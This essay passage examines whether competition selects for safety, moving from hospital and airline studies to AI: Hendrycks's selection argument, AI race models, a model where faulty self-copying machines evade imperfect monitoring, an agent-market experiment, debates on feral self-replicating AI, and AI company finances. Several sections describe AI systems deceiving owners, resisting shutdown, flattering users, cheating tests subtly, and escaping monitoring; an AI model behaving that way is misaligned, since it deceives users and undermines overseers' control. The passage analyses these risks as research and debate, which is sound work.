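English hospitals are a useful test because the government has introduced competition among them twice, under different rules. From 1991 hospitals competed for contracts with local health authorities and could negotiate prices. *Competition and Quality* (Propper, Burgess and Gossage, 2003) measured competition by the number of hospitals within half an hour's drive, and quality by the share of heart-attack patients who died. The government promoted competition until 1995, played it down for two years and then discouraged it, so the researchers could check whether the results changed with the policy.

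A study by Propper and colleagues found that death rates were higher where hospitals had more competitors, and that the gap was widest around 1995. Hospital Healthcare, a trade publication, reported that the decline in quality more than cancelled out a 7% gain from better technology. The final version of the study, published in 2008, also found that competition shortened waiting times. Health authorities could see prices and waiting times but knew little about the quality of treatment, so hospitals had reason to save money on aspects of care that nobody was measuring.

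Heart-attack patients are also unlikely to choose between hospitals, since an ambulance takes them to the nearest one. Propper and colleagues accept that hospitals might have improved other services, for which patients had time to choose, and become better overall.

In 2006 the government tried again, this time setting the price of each treatment centrally, requiring family doctors to offer patients a choice of five hospitals, and publishing more information about quality. *Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2011) compared 162 hospitals in 2003 and 2007. It measured competition with the Herfindahl index, which adds up the squares of the hospitals' percentage shares of patients. The index is 10,000 for a single hospital and 2,500 for four with equal shares, so a lower figure means more competition.

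Before the reform, heart-attack deaths were more common where hospitals faced more competition, but afterwards they were less common there. A 10% lower index of market concentration was then associated with a heart-attack death rate about 2.5% lower, which would take the average rate from 13.2% to about 12.9%. Deaths from all causes also fell, by a smaller proportion, and spending did not rise. When Gaynor and colleagues ran the same comparison on 2001 and 2003, both before the reform, they found no effect.

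The American Economic Association's *When hospitals compete, do patients win?* (2016) gives the figures from the study's final version, published in 2013. Heart-attack survival was 2.3 percentage points higher at hospitals with the most competition than at those with the least, and the lives saved were worth about $479 million a year. The earlier draft put the benefit at $335 million, using the same value of $100,000 for a year of life, so the money estimate is rough.

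Hospitals with low heart-attack death rates in 2003 also gained more planned admissions by 2007 than hospitals with high rates. This shift of patients is selection for quality, though deaths probably fell more because hospitals improved than because patients moved.

The obvious explanation for the reversal is that hospitals could no longer compete on price, so they had to compete on quality. But the government fixed prices and published information at the same time, so the two studies can't show which change mattered more. The explanation also doesn't fit one result well. Patients said that cleanliness and infection rates were among the things they cared about most, yet competition had no clear effect on one visible measure, infections with MRSA, a bacterium that resists many antibiotics. Gaynor and colleagues point out that MRSA also depends on what happens outside hospitals. Still, the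 care that improved was care that patients could hardly choose, so perhaps competition made managers run the whole hospital better instead of working on particular measures.

### Airline profits and accidents

If competition affects safety partly by reducing profits, as Shleifer's argument implies, less profitable firms should be less safe. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, tested this on 35 American airlines between 1957 and 1986. An airline with an operating margin 7.6 percentage points higher in one year had an accident rate 7.4% lower in the next. At the rates of the early 1980s, that would be a drop from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures.

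The link between profit and safety was stronger when Rose compared each airline with itself in other years, so it cannot be explained by some airlines always having managers who are better at both. It seemed strongest among the smaller airlines and absent among the largest, although accidents are so rare that this difference could be chance. The difference was clearer in reports of less serious incidents, but these are less reliable because airlines decide what to report.

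Rose measured profit, not competition. The closest thing to a direct test of competition is the 1978 deregulation of American airlines, which let airlines set their own fares and new ones enter the market. In her data, accident risk did not rise afterward. Airlines also have to meet federal safety standards, which may limit how much a year of low profits reduces safety.

A later study by Madsen, of Brigham Young University, covered 133 American airlines between 1990 and 2007 and found that they were safest when their financial results were either much better or much worse than in the recent past. Each 10% departure from an airline's profit goal, in either direction, went with a 7% lower chance of an accident. Managers just short of a target may look for small savings, though Madsen doubts that they consciously cut back on safety. If he is right, moderate pressure may be more dangerous than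 a real crisis, a pattern that a shortage of money alone would not explain.

Passengers care a great deal about crashes, but crashes are too rare for them to use in comparing airlines. Savage, an economist at Northwestern University, notes that airlines seldom compete openly on safety, and attributes the lack of difference between the main airlines to market failures.

### Four conditions under which selection favours safety

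A safer firm has an advantage only if its care brings in or saves more money than it costs. For example, a precaution might cost $10 per unit sold and remove a one-in-1,000 chance of $20,000 of harm, preventing an average of $10 of harm to buyers and $10 to outsiders. If buyers recognise only half of their own risk, they will pay $5 extra. If injured outsiders win compensation half the time, and the firm has a 72% chance of still being in business to pay, the precaution saves it another $3.60. The careful firm then gets back only $8.60 of the $10 it spends, which puts it at a disadvantage against a careless rival, even though the precaution prevents twice as much harm as it costs. If buyers recognised all of their own risk, they would pay $10 extra, and the firm would get back $13.60.

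The first condition is therefore that quality is visible to the people poor quality would hurt. Published safety scores show this only if they predict actual harm and customers act on them, as patients did when planned admissions rose faster at hospitals with lower death rates. One could test whether customers act on scores by comparing changes in market share or price between products that got a bad score and similar products that did not.

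The second is repeat purchase, which lets buyers punish a fault they discover only after paying and gives the seller future business to lose. Researchers can test whether it works by comparing how often customers return after good and bad service, provided that faults appear before the next purchase and customers can switch easily. An AI company with monthly subscribers has repeat purchase, but a subscriber may never notice a rare and serious fault. Repeat purchase also favours safety only if the returning customer is the one at risk. In New York, drivers came back less often to inspection stations that failed their cars, so repeat purchase rewarded leniency.

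Competition rewards firms for avoiding harm to outsiders only if firms are held liable for that harm. The existence of a liability law is weak evidence that they are. Better evidence would be the share of harmful events that lead to a payment or penalty, and how the payment compares with the damage. Insurance premiums are also useful evidence, because an insurer that charges careful firms less turns a distant risk into a cost that managers face this year. The firm also needs enough assets or insurance to pay, since a company worth $10 million has little more to fear from a $1 billion claim than from a $10 million one.

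Finally, the firm has to expect to still exist when the harm appears. One can test this by comparing the usual delay before harm appears with the firm's likely lifetime, and by checking when its debts fall due and whether its cash would last through a bad year. A more direct test is whether firms spend less on maintenance or testing as they approach bankruptcy. A short expected life doesn't always make firms careless. About three-quarters of New York's new testing stations closed within two years, yet the new stations with no rivals nearby were stricter than established ones.

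## 2023 to 2026: the selection argument applied to AI

Most of the writing on selection and AI since 2023 is about whether competition will produce dangerous AI systems, whereas the studies of hospitals, airlines and testing stations are about organisations. Much of it responds to *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023), which argued that rivalry between companies and between armies would favour systems that spread at people's expense.

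### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in the development of AI, and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. From this he concludes that the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish.

To support the first premise, he argues that AI systems will meet Lewontin's three conditions. They will vary, because an army, a bank and a household want different things from them. They will inherit traits, because developers start from earlier versions and reuse the data and methods that worked. And some will spread faster than others. A system may spread because it is useful, but also because it only seems useful, is awkward to switch off, or is good at gaining money and influence.

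Competition then weakens human control in small steps. A company lets an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, write advertisements from detailed instructions. After a year without mistakes, the company stops checking its work. Later it just tells the agent to plan the next campaign, and eventually it gives the agent a bank account and the power to hire people. Rivals that keep a person in charge of every step are slower and have higher costs.

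Some companies will also loosen the rules. An agent told not to get caught breaking the law has all the options of an agent told never to break it, and some more, so Hendrycks expects it to do better. That holds only if the agent judges the risks well. A shortcut that earns $1 million but carries a 5% chance of a $30 million fine loses $500,000 on average.

Hendrycks defines selfish behaviour as behaviour that spreads a system's own information, often at the expense of others. It requires no intention, and one of his examples is a parasitic fluke that makes an ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat them both. He says an AI system that takes over a person's job is often selfish in this sense. This definition makes the second premise easier to accept but less alarming, since the washing machine also spread at the expense of people who did laundry for a living. It would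 take a separate argument to show that the frightening behaviours, such as deceiving an owner or resisting shutdown, help a system spread.

Hendrycks's historical evidence is about how well people understand AI. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion using explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero, which learned chess in the 2010s by playing against itself, could easily have beaten Deep Blue, but its reasons for a move were much harder to follow. Language models then picked up abilities their developers had not expected, including explaining how to make bombs. Hendrycks infers that competition has been eroding safety. But researchers might have adopted the stronger method without competition, because they wanted a program that played well. A system can also be hard to understand without being selfish.

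### Companies, models and agents

Hendrycks switches between competing companies and competing AI systems, so it helps to separate companies from models and agents. A model is a trained AI system, such as GPT-4. An agent is a model applied to a task, with its own instructions and tools, so one model can run thousands of different agents.

| What competes | What carries its traits forward | How it disappears |
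|---|---|---|
| Company | Staff, routines, imitation by rivals, purchase by another firm | It runs out of money, or another company buys it |
| Model | Copies of the trained system, and reuse of its data and methods | Its developer withdraws it, or people stop running it |
| Agent | Copies of its instructions, usually with changes | Its user switches to another agent |

Selection between companies and selection within them can push in opposite directions. Suppose two companies each run half of all agents. In the first company 80% of the agents are careful, and in the second 40% are, so 60% of all agents are careful. A year later the first company has grown and runs 60% of all agents. But customers of both companies have been dropping careful agents because they are slow, so the proportions have fallen to 65% and 25%, and only 49% of all agents are now careful. The first company's growth raised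 the overall share by four percentage points, while the changes inside the two companies lowered it by fifteen.

A company can also prosper by replacing its old models with better ones, and a company that lets anyone download its model may go bankrupt while the model continues to spread. So evidence that selection changes agents does not establish that it changes companies in the same way.

### A race between safe and unsafe companies

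*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models companies that race in pairs to bring a new kind of AI to market. A safe company pays for precautions. An unsafe company skips them and works faster, but it may have a disaster and lose everything it would have won.

*B*/*W* is the value of the prize divided by the time a safe company needs to win it, *c* is the cost of precautions, *s* is the speed of an unsafe company relative to a safe one, and *p* is the unsafe company's chance of avoiding disaster. The payoffs below assume no regulation and leave out a small income that every company receives. The numbers use the values in the paper's main example: a prize of 100 per period, a cost of 1, a speed advantage of 1.5 and a 60% risk of disaster.

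| | Against a safe rival | Against an unsafe rival |
|---|---:|---:|
| Safe company earns | *B*/2*W* − *c* = 49 | −*c* = −1 |
| Unsafe company earns | *psB*/*W* = 60 | *psB*/2*W* = 30 |

The two companies face a prisoner's dilemma. Each earns more by being unsafe, whatever its rival does, but they earn 30 each if both are unsafe and would earn 49 each if both were safe.

A company that skips precautions is *s* times as fast as one that takes them. If precautions are cheap relative to the prize, two safe companies earn more than two unsafe ones whenever the risk of disaster is above 1 − 1/*s*. But companies that copy their more successful rivals will end up unsafe unless the risk is above 1 − 1/(3*s*). Bova and his co-authors call the range between these limits the dilemma zone. It runs from 33% to 78% when *s* is 1.5, and from 50% to 83% when *s* is 2.

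Near the top of the zone, the difficulty is mistrust. At a risk of 70%, a company that knows its rival is safe does better by being safe too, earning 49 instead of 45. But if the rival is unsafe, a safe company loses 1, while an unsafe one earns 22.5. A company that has no idea whether its rival will be safe therefore earns more on average by skipping precautions.

In this model, unsafe behaviour spreads because companies imitate those that earn more, and no company closes. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that the largest AI companies may look further ahead and imitate less than the model assumes.

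The model also measures what is good for society only by the companies' own earnings. Few managers would knowingly accept a one-in-three chance of disaster. At a risk of 5%, two unsafe companies earn about 71 each, so by this measure society should want them to race. If a disaster also hurts people outside the companies, the zone where private and public interests conflict extends down to much lower risks, and at low risks the conflict comes entirely from this externality.

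The paper mainly compares ways of paying private inspectors. If an inspector has a 60% chance of catching an unsafe company and then slows it to half the safe speed, being safe becomes the better choice whatever the rival does. Inspecting this thoroughly costs the inspector 1 per company. If the government pays a bounty only when an inspector catches an unsafe company, companies behave safely when inspectors are thorough. Thorough inspectors then catch nobody and lose money, so they stop being thorough.

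Bova and colleagues recommend paying every inspector (1.2, for example) and taking the money back from any who miss an unsafe company. A thorough inspector whose companies behave safely then nets 0.2, and a lax one ends up with nothing. Even this scheme works imperfectly in their simulations, because companies sometimes become safe out of habit, inspectors relax when nothing goes wrong, and unsafe behaviour returns.

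### Machines that make machines

In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, Ely and Szentes (2024) studied selection among the AI systems that firms use. In their model, every firm owns one machine and decides how much electricity to give it. The software divides the machine's output between new machines and goods for people. Each new machine runs a copy of the same software. An efficient machine makes one replacement for itself and turns the rest of its output into goods.

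Suppose that a copying error creates a machine that makes 1.1 new machines instead of one, and slightly fewer goods. If buyers cannot tell the two types apart, both sell at the same price and receive the same electricity. Starting from one machine in a thousand, the faulty type makes up about 10% of the total after 50 generations and 93% after 100, if nothing else changes. A type that makes even more machines can then displace it. The only stable outcome is that machines make nothing but machines and people have nothing to consume.

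If buyers can read a machine's software perfectly, the efficient outcome can be stable. Buyers pay nothing for the faulty type, so a firm that owns a faulty machine would lose money by letting it make extra copies and therefore gives it less electricity.

One might expect fairly good information to work fairly well. Ely and Szentes prove that it does not, however good it is. In their third case, buyers see how many machines a given machine has made, but with a random error of up to some amount *a*. A faulty machine that makes *h* copies escapes notice unless the reading comes out above 1 + *a*, which an efficient machine could never produce. Even if buyers destroy all the copies whenever that happens, the faulty type still grows each generation by a factor of at least

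*h* × chance of escaping notice

For a machine with a small enough fault, this is above one, because the chance of detection is smaller than the advantage in copies.

Suppose the probability of an error in a reading falls linearly with the size of the error, reaching zero at 10%. Buyers then catch 12.5% of machines that make 1.05 copies, so the number of these machines shrinks by about 8% a generation. They catch only 0.5% of machines that make 1.01 copies, so the number of those grows by about 0.5% a generation.

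At that rate, the faulty type takes about 140 generations to double. If readings are never wrong by more than 1%, the fastest-growing fault takes about 14,000. In this model, better monitoring cannot prevent the takeover, but it can delay it too long to matter in practice.

The proof also requires errors to become steadily rarer as they approach the limit. If every error up to 10% were equally likely, then 5% of the time buyers would catch the machine that makes 1.01 copies, and it could die out.

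A more practical objection is that a real company can keep a tested copy of its original software and reinstall it, whereas the machines in the model always copy their own. The model applies better where companies use one AI system to help train the next, a practice Ely and Szentes mention, because a small fault may then pass unnoticed into the new system.

### Paying agents for accuracy or for brevity

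Unlike the two models, the experiment by Pilgrim and colleagues used actual AI, in a market of twenty agents that solved arithmetic problems. All the agents ran on the same language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their standing instructions. In each of 25 rounds they received a problem such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). The researchers ran each of two markets ten times, along with a control in which money played no part.

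In both markets, an agent earned 100 units for any answer, right or wrong. One market fined it 500 units for a wrong answer. The other had no fine but charged one unit for each token of output (a word or part of a word).

| | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens, first round | Tokens, last round |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Fine for wrong answers | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charge for output | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
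| Control | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

In the market with fines, an agent had to be right 80% of the time to break even. At the starting accuracy, it lost 215 units a round and would go bankrupt in about five rounds. In the market that charged for output, agents lost money at about the same rate at first. By the last round they lost about 60 units a round on average, so selection had produced agents that survived longer but were still unprofitable.

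Neither the agents nor the model that rewrote the instructions for their successors had information about how the market paid agents or the risk of bankruptcy. The agents also had no memory of earlier rounds, so they could not have planned their behaviour to suit the market. The instructions changed because some agents lasted and others did not. By the end, agents in one market had instructions such as "Double-check your calculations", and those in the other had instructions such as "You are a silent calculator".

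Accuracy collapsed in the second market because it is a trait correlated with output length, even though nothing there rewarded wrong answers. The model multiplies large numbers more reliably when it writes out the steps, which takes tokens. Across 1,751 agents, the correlation between accuracy and output length was 0.82. It was 0.78 in the control, so the connection comes from the model and not from the way the market paid.

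Accuracy in the control rose by 29 points, although nobody rewarded it. With only ten runs, this rise is not statistically significant, but it may mean that the rewriting itself tends to produce longer and more careful instructions. If so, selection accounts for only about 27 of the 57 points by which accuracy rose in the market with fines. Its effect in the other market would be larger than it first appears, since accuracy there ended 57 points below the control. Output in the market with fines was not significantly longer than in the control, so selection may not have caused the change in length.

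Selection also reduced variety quickly. In eight of the ten runs that charged for output, every agent in the last round descended from a single founder, which never happened in the control. Chance can affect results in a population of twenty, but chance alone would not have put all ten runs below every run of the market with fines.

Pilgrim and colleagues tested only one model on one kind of task, and adjusted some of the settings in a pilot. Their agents never traded or communicated with each other. The least realistic feature is probably the buyer in the second market, who keeps paying full price for answers that are wrong nine times out of ten. A buyer who checked the answers would stop paying, but people often cannot check or don't bother to. Most real users do pay for the length of the output in some way.

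The researchers did not test a market that charged for both length and mistakes, but their averages suggest which agents would do better in one. The final agents in the market with fines used 283 more tokens per answer than those in the market that charged for output, and made 84 fewer mistakes per 100 answers. At one unit per token, the accurate agents would therefore do better if each mistake cost more than about 340 units. With a smaller fine, the silent agents would still win.

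Similar side effects can arise in training. Pilgrim and colleagues cite El and Zou's *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), which found that models trained further to win an audience's approval in a competitive setting also showed more harmful behaviour. The models changed through training, not because unsuccessful agents went bankrupt, so a company could cause the same problem just by trying hard to please its customers.

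Selection does not always make agents behave worse. In another experiment that Pilgrim and colleagues describe, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had agents play a game of giving over ten generations. The more successful half of each generation survived, and new agents received their advice. Agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more cooperative, while those built on GPT-4o became less cooperative. The experiment had no control without selection, but it still gives reason to doubt that selection leads to selfishness regardless of which agents it acts on.

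Selfishness may also be the wrong thing to worry about, as Ramsey and Tao argue in their 2026 paper *Selfishness Is Not the Reason Evolutionary AI Is Dangerous*. The arithmetic market is at least an example of harm without self-interest. Its agents became nearly useless to anyone who wanted a right answer, though none was pursuing an aim of its own.

### Breeding and going feral

In 2025 *The Selfish Machine?*, by the philosophers Boudry and Friederich, objected that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. Lewontin's conditions are broad enough to cover dog breeding as well as the evolution of wolves. But the claim that selection produces selfish creatures is true only of blind selection, where nobody chooses the traits. People bred many kinds of dog to be obedient, and often killed dogs that attacked them. Such artificial selection can favour unselfishness.

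Boudry and Friederich's test is who controls reproduction. People decided to build and release GPT-5; GPT-4 did not produce it by competing in the wild and copying itself. If AI systems began to copy themselves without permission, they would be like domestic animals that have gone feral, and Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that this could be very dangerous. They also accept that domesticated AI systems are not necessarily safe, since some people breed dogs to fight and an army might select AI systems for killing.

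Boudry and Friederich then ask whether market competition could produce selfish AI systems against everyone's wishes. They doubt it, pointing out that aircraft and nuclear reactors became safer even though their makers competed. But regulators set standards in both industries. Airlines may also be a poor example of competition over safety. The two write that airlines compete by publishing their safety records, but Savage found that airlines seldom compete openly on safety.

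Boudry and Friederich acknowledge two ways in which AI is harder to control than a reactor. It has far more uses, and so more ways to go wrong, and its makers understand it less well. To the second point, they reply that farmers bred plants and animals for thousands of years without understanding genetics, though they add that this sometimes went wrong, as when potato varieties turned poisonous. No farmer wanted that, just as nobody in the arithmetic market wanted wrong answers. Artificial selection makes AI systems less likely to become selfish, but it can still produce harmful traits that nobody chose.

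Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, two biologists and an AI researcher, gave a stronger warning in *Evolvable AI* (April 2026). They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the standards and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. Boudry and Friederich draw much the same distinction, but Müller and his colleagues think current methods are moving towards the ecosystem scenario.

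One of their examples is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that repeatedly rewrites its own code and tests the new versions. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry replied that people were still the breeders because they had chosen the tests. That seems right about this program. Tierra, a simulation in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time, is a clear case of an ecosystem. It has produced parasites and parasites of parasites, but only inside a closed system.

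Müller and his co-authors also argue that the comparison with farm animals is too reassuring. A cow that gives more milk is no harder to control, but people select AI systems for intelligence, which lets humans control other animals. Boudry answers that chess programs have become far better than any human player without becoming harder to control. But a chess program can only choose chess moves, so this is weak evidence about an agent that can send email and spend money.

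Another dispute is over how much it matters that many people do the selecting. A company may select for obedience, but a social media platform that uses its model may select for engagement, and a criminal for skill at breaking into computers. Müller and colleagues add, in a passage Boudry quotes, that "markets can select for time-to-market over safety". Boudry replies that selection by many people is still breeding, and that different dog breeders produced very different dogs. If harm results, he says, it will come from what people want, as with tobacco companies that design addictive cigarettes.

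This may justify the word "domestication", but it offers little reassurance about safety, because competition could make AI more harmful whether or not the selection is blind. People design cigarettes deliberately, for example, and smokers still get lung cancer.

Müller and colleagues also warn that imperfect control can select for ways around it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Boudry accepts this for AI systems that have gone feral, which he thinks will plausibly happen at some point. He expects a long contest with no permanent winner, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software.

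The same problem can affect breeding. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 versions of an agent, of which 50 cheat in obvious ways and 50 in subtle ways. If the tests remove 90% of the obvious cheats but only 10% of the subtle ones, cheating falls from 10% of the versions to about 5%, but 45 of the 50 remaining cheats are subtle and therefore harder to find.

Boudry put a shorter version of his objections in a letter to the journal that had published the warning. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) say in *Reply to Boudry* that he agrees that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be a serious threat, but thinks they exaggerate how close it is. They appeal to the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage.

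In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry responds that this principle ignores what people lose by giving up a technology. His main example is nuclear power, where he blames excessive caution for deaths from fossil fuel air pollution. The objection is stronger against a ban on AI than against a ban on releasing agents that copy themselves, because the second ban would give up much less. Boudry himself supports a ban on releasing such agents.

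They also disagree about deception. Müller and colleagues say it already emerges in training. Boudry thinks language models produce only the appearance of deception, because a model has no interests and its future does not depend on whether it deceives anyone. But its future can depend on whether it pleases people. If users prefer flattering answers and a company keeps the versions they prefer, flattery will spread, whatever is happening inside the model.

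The two sides are fairly close on what to do. According to a press release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, a Hungarian institute, Müller and colleagues want humans to have complete central control over the reproduction of AI systems. That would be difficult for models that anyone can download, copy and alter. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, point out that regulators also need a way to measure when a system has moved from breeding towards an ecosystem. Without one, the two sides could disagree about whether a given system is closer to breeding or to an ecosystem.

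### What carries over to companies

If people breed AI systems, it matters a great deal which breeders stay in business. A breeder who refuses to sell guard dogs that snap at children has higher costs. If buyers cannot tell her dogs from a competitor's, she cannot charge more for them, just as the owners of good cars cannot in Akerlof's example. The average guard dog can then become more dangerous, even if no dog escapes and no breeder wants dangerous dogs. So even if Boudry and Friederich are right about AI models, careful AI companies could still lose to careless ones.

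The arithmetic market does not show that they will. In the runs that charged for output, about two agents went bankrupt per round, or 50 in 25 rounds. An industry of ten large companies that lost one every two years would take a century to reach the same number. Hendrycks's point that AI systems can pass through many generations quickly applies to models and agents, but not to the companies that make them. Over a few years, closures are therefore likely to change AI companies less than imitation or shifts of customers and capital.

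Managers can also see what the market pays for and respond in ways that the arithmetic agents in the experiment could not. They may drop a precaution as soon as it starts to reduce sales, long before their company is in danger of closing. But they may also advertise the precaution, charge more for it or ask for a law that makes their rivals adopt it.

The lesson about correlated traits does apply to companies. If care takes time, investors who reward only fast growth might unintentionally favor less careful companies. The strength of this effect depends on how closely care and delay are linked, and that link need not be permanent. With a calculator, the arithmetic agents could have been both brief and accurate, and charging for output would have done little harm. Similarly, a company that found a faster way to test its products would have less need to choose between speed and care.

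## 2023 to 2026: money, electricity and which AI companies grow

Investors can influence which AI companies grow because developing AI costs more than most of the companies earn. The fullest public accounts are those of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and filed a prospectus in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, 14 times as much as a year earlier (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*). It also reported a loss of about $80 billion, most of it non-cash. Anthropic had issued notes that convert into shares, and accounting rules required it to record a loss when the notes rose in value. Without this and other non-cash costs, such as paying staff in shares, it made an operating profit of $1.6 billion.

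In the third quarter Anthropic had revenue of $17.0 billion and an operating loss of $567 million. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that the loss came mainly from renting $5.0 billion of computing power at short notice and from a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching donations.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has not published such a filing. It told investors that its revenue rose by nearly 50% to $10 billion in the third quarter, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. Its operating loss rose from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion, as Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, so it spent about $2.09 for every dollar it took in. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, made its first profit as a public company. Parekh (2026) attributes this to its AI business in *Anthropic's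 $750 Billion Compute Bill, SpaceX's AI Profit*.

| Company | Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | Result | Recent fundraising |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Anthropic | $17.0 billion | Operating loss of $0.6 billion | $81.3 billion from selling shares |
| OpenAI | $10 billion | Operating loss of $10.9 billion | Seeking $20 billion from investors |
| SpaceX | about $14.6 billion, including rockets and satellites | Profit | $40 billion in loans |

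In the first half of 2025, Anthropic had revenue of $1.16 billion and OpenAI, according to press reports, about $4.3 billion. Anthropic's share of their combined revenue rose from about 21% in that period to about 63% in the second quarter of 2026. Over the next three months, Anthropic's revenue grew by another 47%, but its share stayed at 63% because OpenAI grew just as fast. The replicator equation implies that a company's share does not rise, however fast the company grows, if its rival grows at the same rate.

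### How much electricity matters

One gigawatt supplied all year is 8.76 terawatt-hours of electricity, about as much as 800,000 American homes use. Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2025 and expects 5 in 2026, 9.5 in 2027 and more than 15 in 2028, according to Parekh's *Anthropic's Mega Data Center Sprint* (2026). The International Energy Agency estimated that all the world's data centres used 415 terawatt-hours in 2024. Five gigawatts of capacity running constantly for a year would use about a tenth of that.

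OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, wrote in January 2026 that the company's computing capacity had grown from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025. Over the same years, its annualised revenue grew from $2 billion to $6 billion and then to more than $20 billion. That is about $10 billion per gigawatt in each year. This steady ratio is consistent with electricity limiting how much OpenAI could sell, but also with OpenAI buying enough computing power to meet the demand it foresaw.

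Anthropic's filing contains more direct evidence of a shortage. The company wrote that it had "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment" in which customers wanted more than it could supply, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). Anthropic had a reason to describe demand this way because it was selling shares, but it also paid well above its usual rates for $5.0 billion of short-notice capacity, which it is unlikely to have done if it had idle servers.

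For AI companies, getting power soon matters more than getting it cheaply. At $60 per megawatt-hour, a year's electricity for a one-gigawatt site costs about $530 million. If the site brings in $10 billion a year, as OpenAI's figures suggest, opening a year late would lose the company $10 billion in revenue, while doubling the price of electricity would add about $530 million a year to its costs. Anthropic has accordingly accepted some power and data-centre contracts that last 20 years, require payment whether or not it uses the capacity, and put no limit on the fuel costs it must cover. In Lotka's terms, AI companies are still competing more to tap new energy than to economise on what they have.

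### Shareholders and lenders

Shareholders and lenders favour different companies because they have different rights. A shareholder owns part of a company and has no right to get the money back on any particular date, while a lender has a right to fixed payments and can usually seize assets or force a bankruptcy if the borrower misses one.

Suppose two companies each need $45 billion. Company A is certain to be worth $60 billion in five years. Company B has a one-in-five chance of being worth $500 billion and will otherwise be worth nothing. Shareholders who can spread their money over many such companies will prefer B, because it is worth $100 billion on average. A lender will prefer A, because A is certain to repay and the lender earns the same interest however large the borrower becomes. B resembles the bold firms in the Kelly example, and shareholders' money keeps such firms going for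 longer.

A company funded by shareholders can lose billions every quarter as long as new investors expect it to grow. OpenAI has done so for years, but in autumn 2026 it secured only about $11 billion of the $30 billion it sought and cut its target to $20 billion (Ma, 2026, *The AI boom is facing another supply crunch*). In November Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its IPO, a record according to CBS News (2026, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*). The IPO price valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*).

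The company closer to making a profit raised far more. This fits the idea that capital goes to companies whose profits can repay it, but Anthropic also had higher revenue and had grown faster over the previous year. Two companies are too few to separate these explanations. Anthropic's new shareholders have almost no say in running it, so if they lose patience they can do little except sell.

Companies can also use shareholders' money to back obligations that are much like debt. Anthropic has used its funds to back long contracts for computing power, and these commitments totaled $895.4 billion in its amended filing. About $213.8 billion of that total depends on conditions, such as a supplier securing financing, or comes from contracts that can still end early. Press reports give lower totals, such as $567 billion in Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026),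 because they count different contracts at different dates.

Anthropic expected to pay $69.8 billion of the total in the year after September 2026. If its revenue stayed at its third-quarter level, it would take in $67.8 billion that year, which would not cover those payments, let alone salaries. It could draw on its cash, $122 billion before the share sale, so it is in no immediate danger. But it signed these contracts because it expected to grow, and it has to keep growing to pay for them. Its customers can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*.

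### A $45 billion loan

Consider a hypothetical loan of $45 billion, at 8% interest, to build and equip a one-gigawatt data centre. If the owner repays it in equal amounts at the end of each year, the yearly payment on a loan *L* at interest rate *r* over *n* years is

payment = *L* × *r* ÷ (1 − (1 + *r*)^(−*n*))

| Length of loan | Yearly payment | Total paid | Still owed after five years |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
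| 5 years | $11.3 billion | $56.4 billion | nothing |
| 15 years | $5.3 billion | $78.9 billion | $35.3 billion |

The longer loan has lower annual payments but is riskier for the lender. Chips and other equipment account for around 80% of a data centre's cost, according to Tully, so about $36 billion of the loan pays for equipment and $9 billion for the building and its power supply. The building may last for decades, but nobody knows how long the chips will be worth running. Anthropic's leases on equipment from the chip company Broadcom last five years. If the chips are nearly worthless after five years, the owner with the 15-year loan will still owe $35.3 billion on a building and power supply that cost $9 billion.

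Borrowing for the equipment over five years and for the building over 15 would avoid this. But the payments would be about $10.1 billion a year for the first five years, almost as much as on the five-year loan.

A chip can also lose much of its earning power while it still works perfectly. *Are the Neoclouds Done?* (Feeley, 2026) reports that the market rent for Nvidia's H100 chip fell by about 57% between the second half of 2023 and October 2025. Suppose the site earns $14 billion after running costs in its first year, and that this income then falls by 20% a year. At 8% interest, ten years of that income is worth $47.5 billion today, which is more than the site costs. Yet the owner can't repay a five-year loan. Income falls just short of the payment in the second year, and even an owner who has saved every spare dollar runs out of money in the fourth.

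With the 15-year loan, the same site's income covers every payment for five years and leaves $20.8 billion. The owner needs to keep most of that money for when income drops below the payments. If the owner pays it out as dividends, the lender will probably take a loss, for much the same reason that large payouts shortened firms' lives in Dutta and Radner's model.

Selecting for profit can therefore give different results from selecting for profit that comes soon enough to repay a loan. A lender who insists on repayment within five years will close a site that would be profitable over ten. A 15-year term will keep that site open, along with some sites that never earn back their cost.

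### Which borrowers lenders trust

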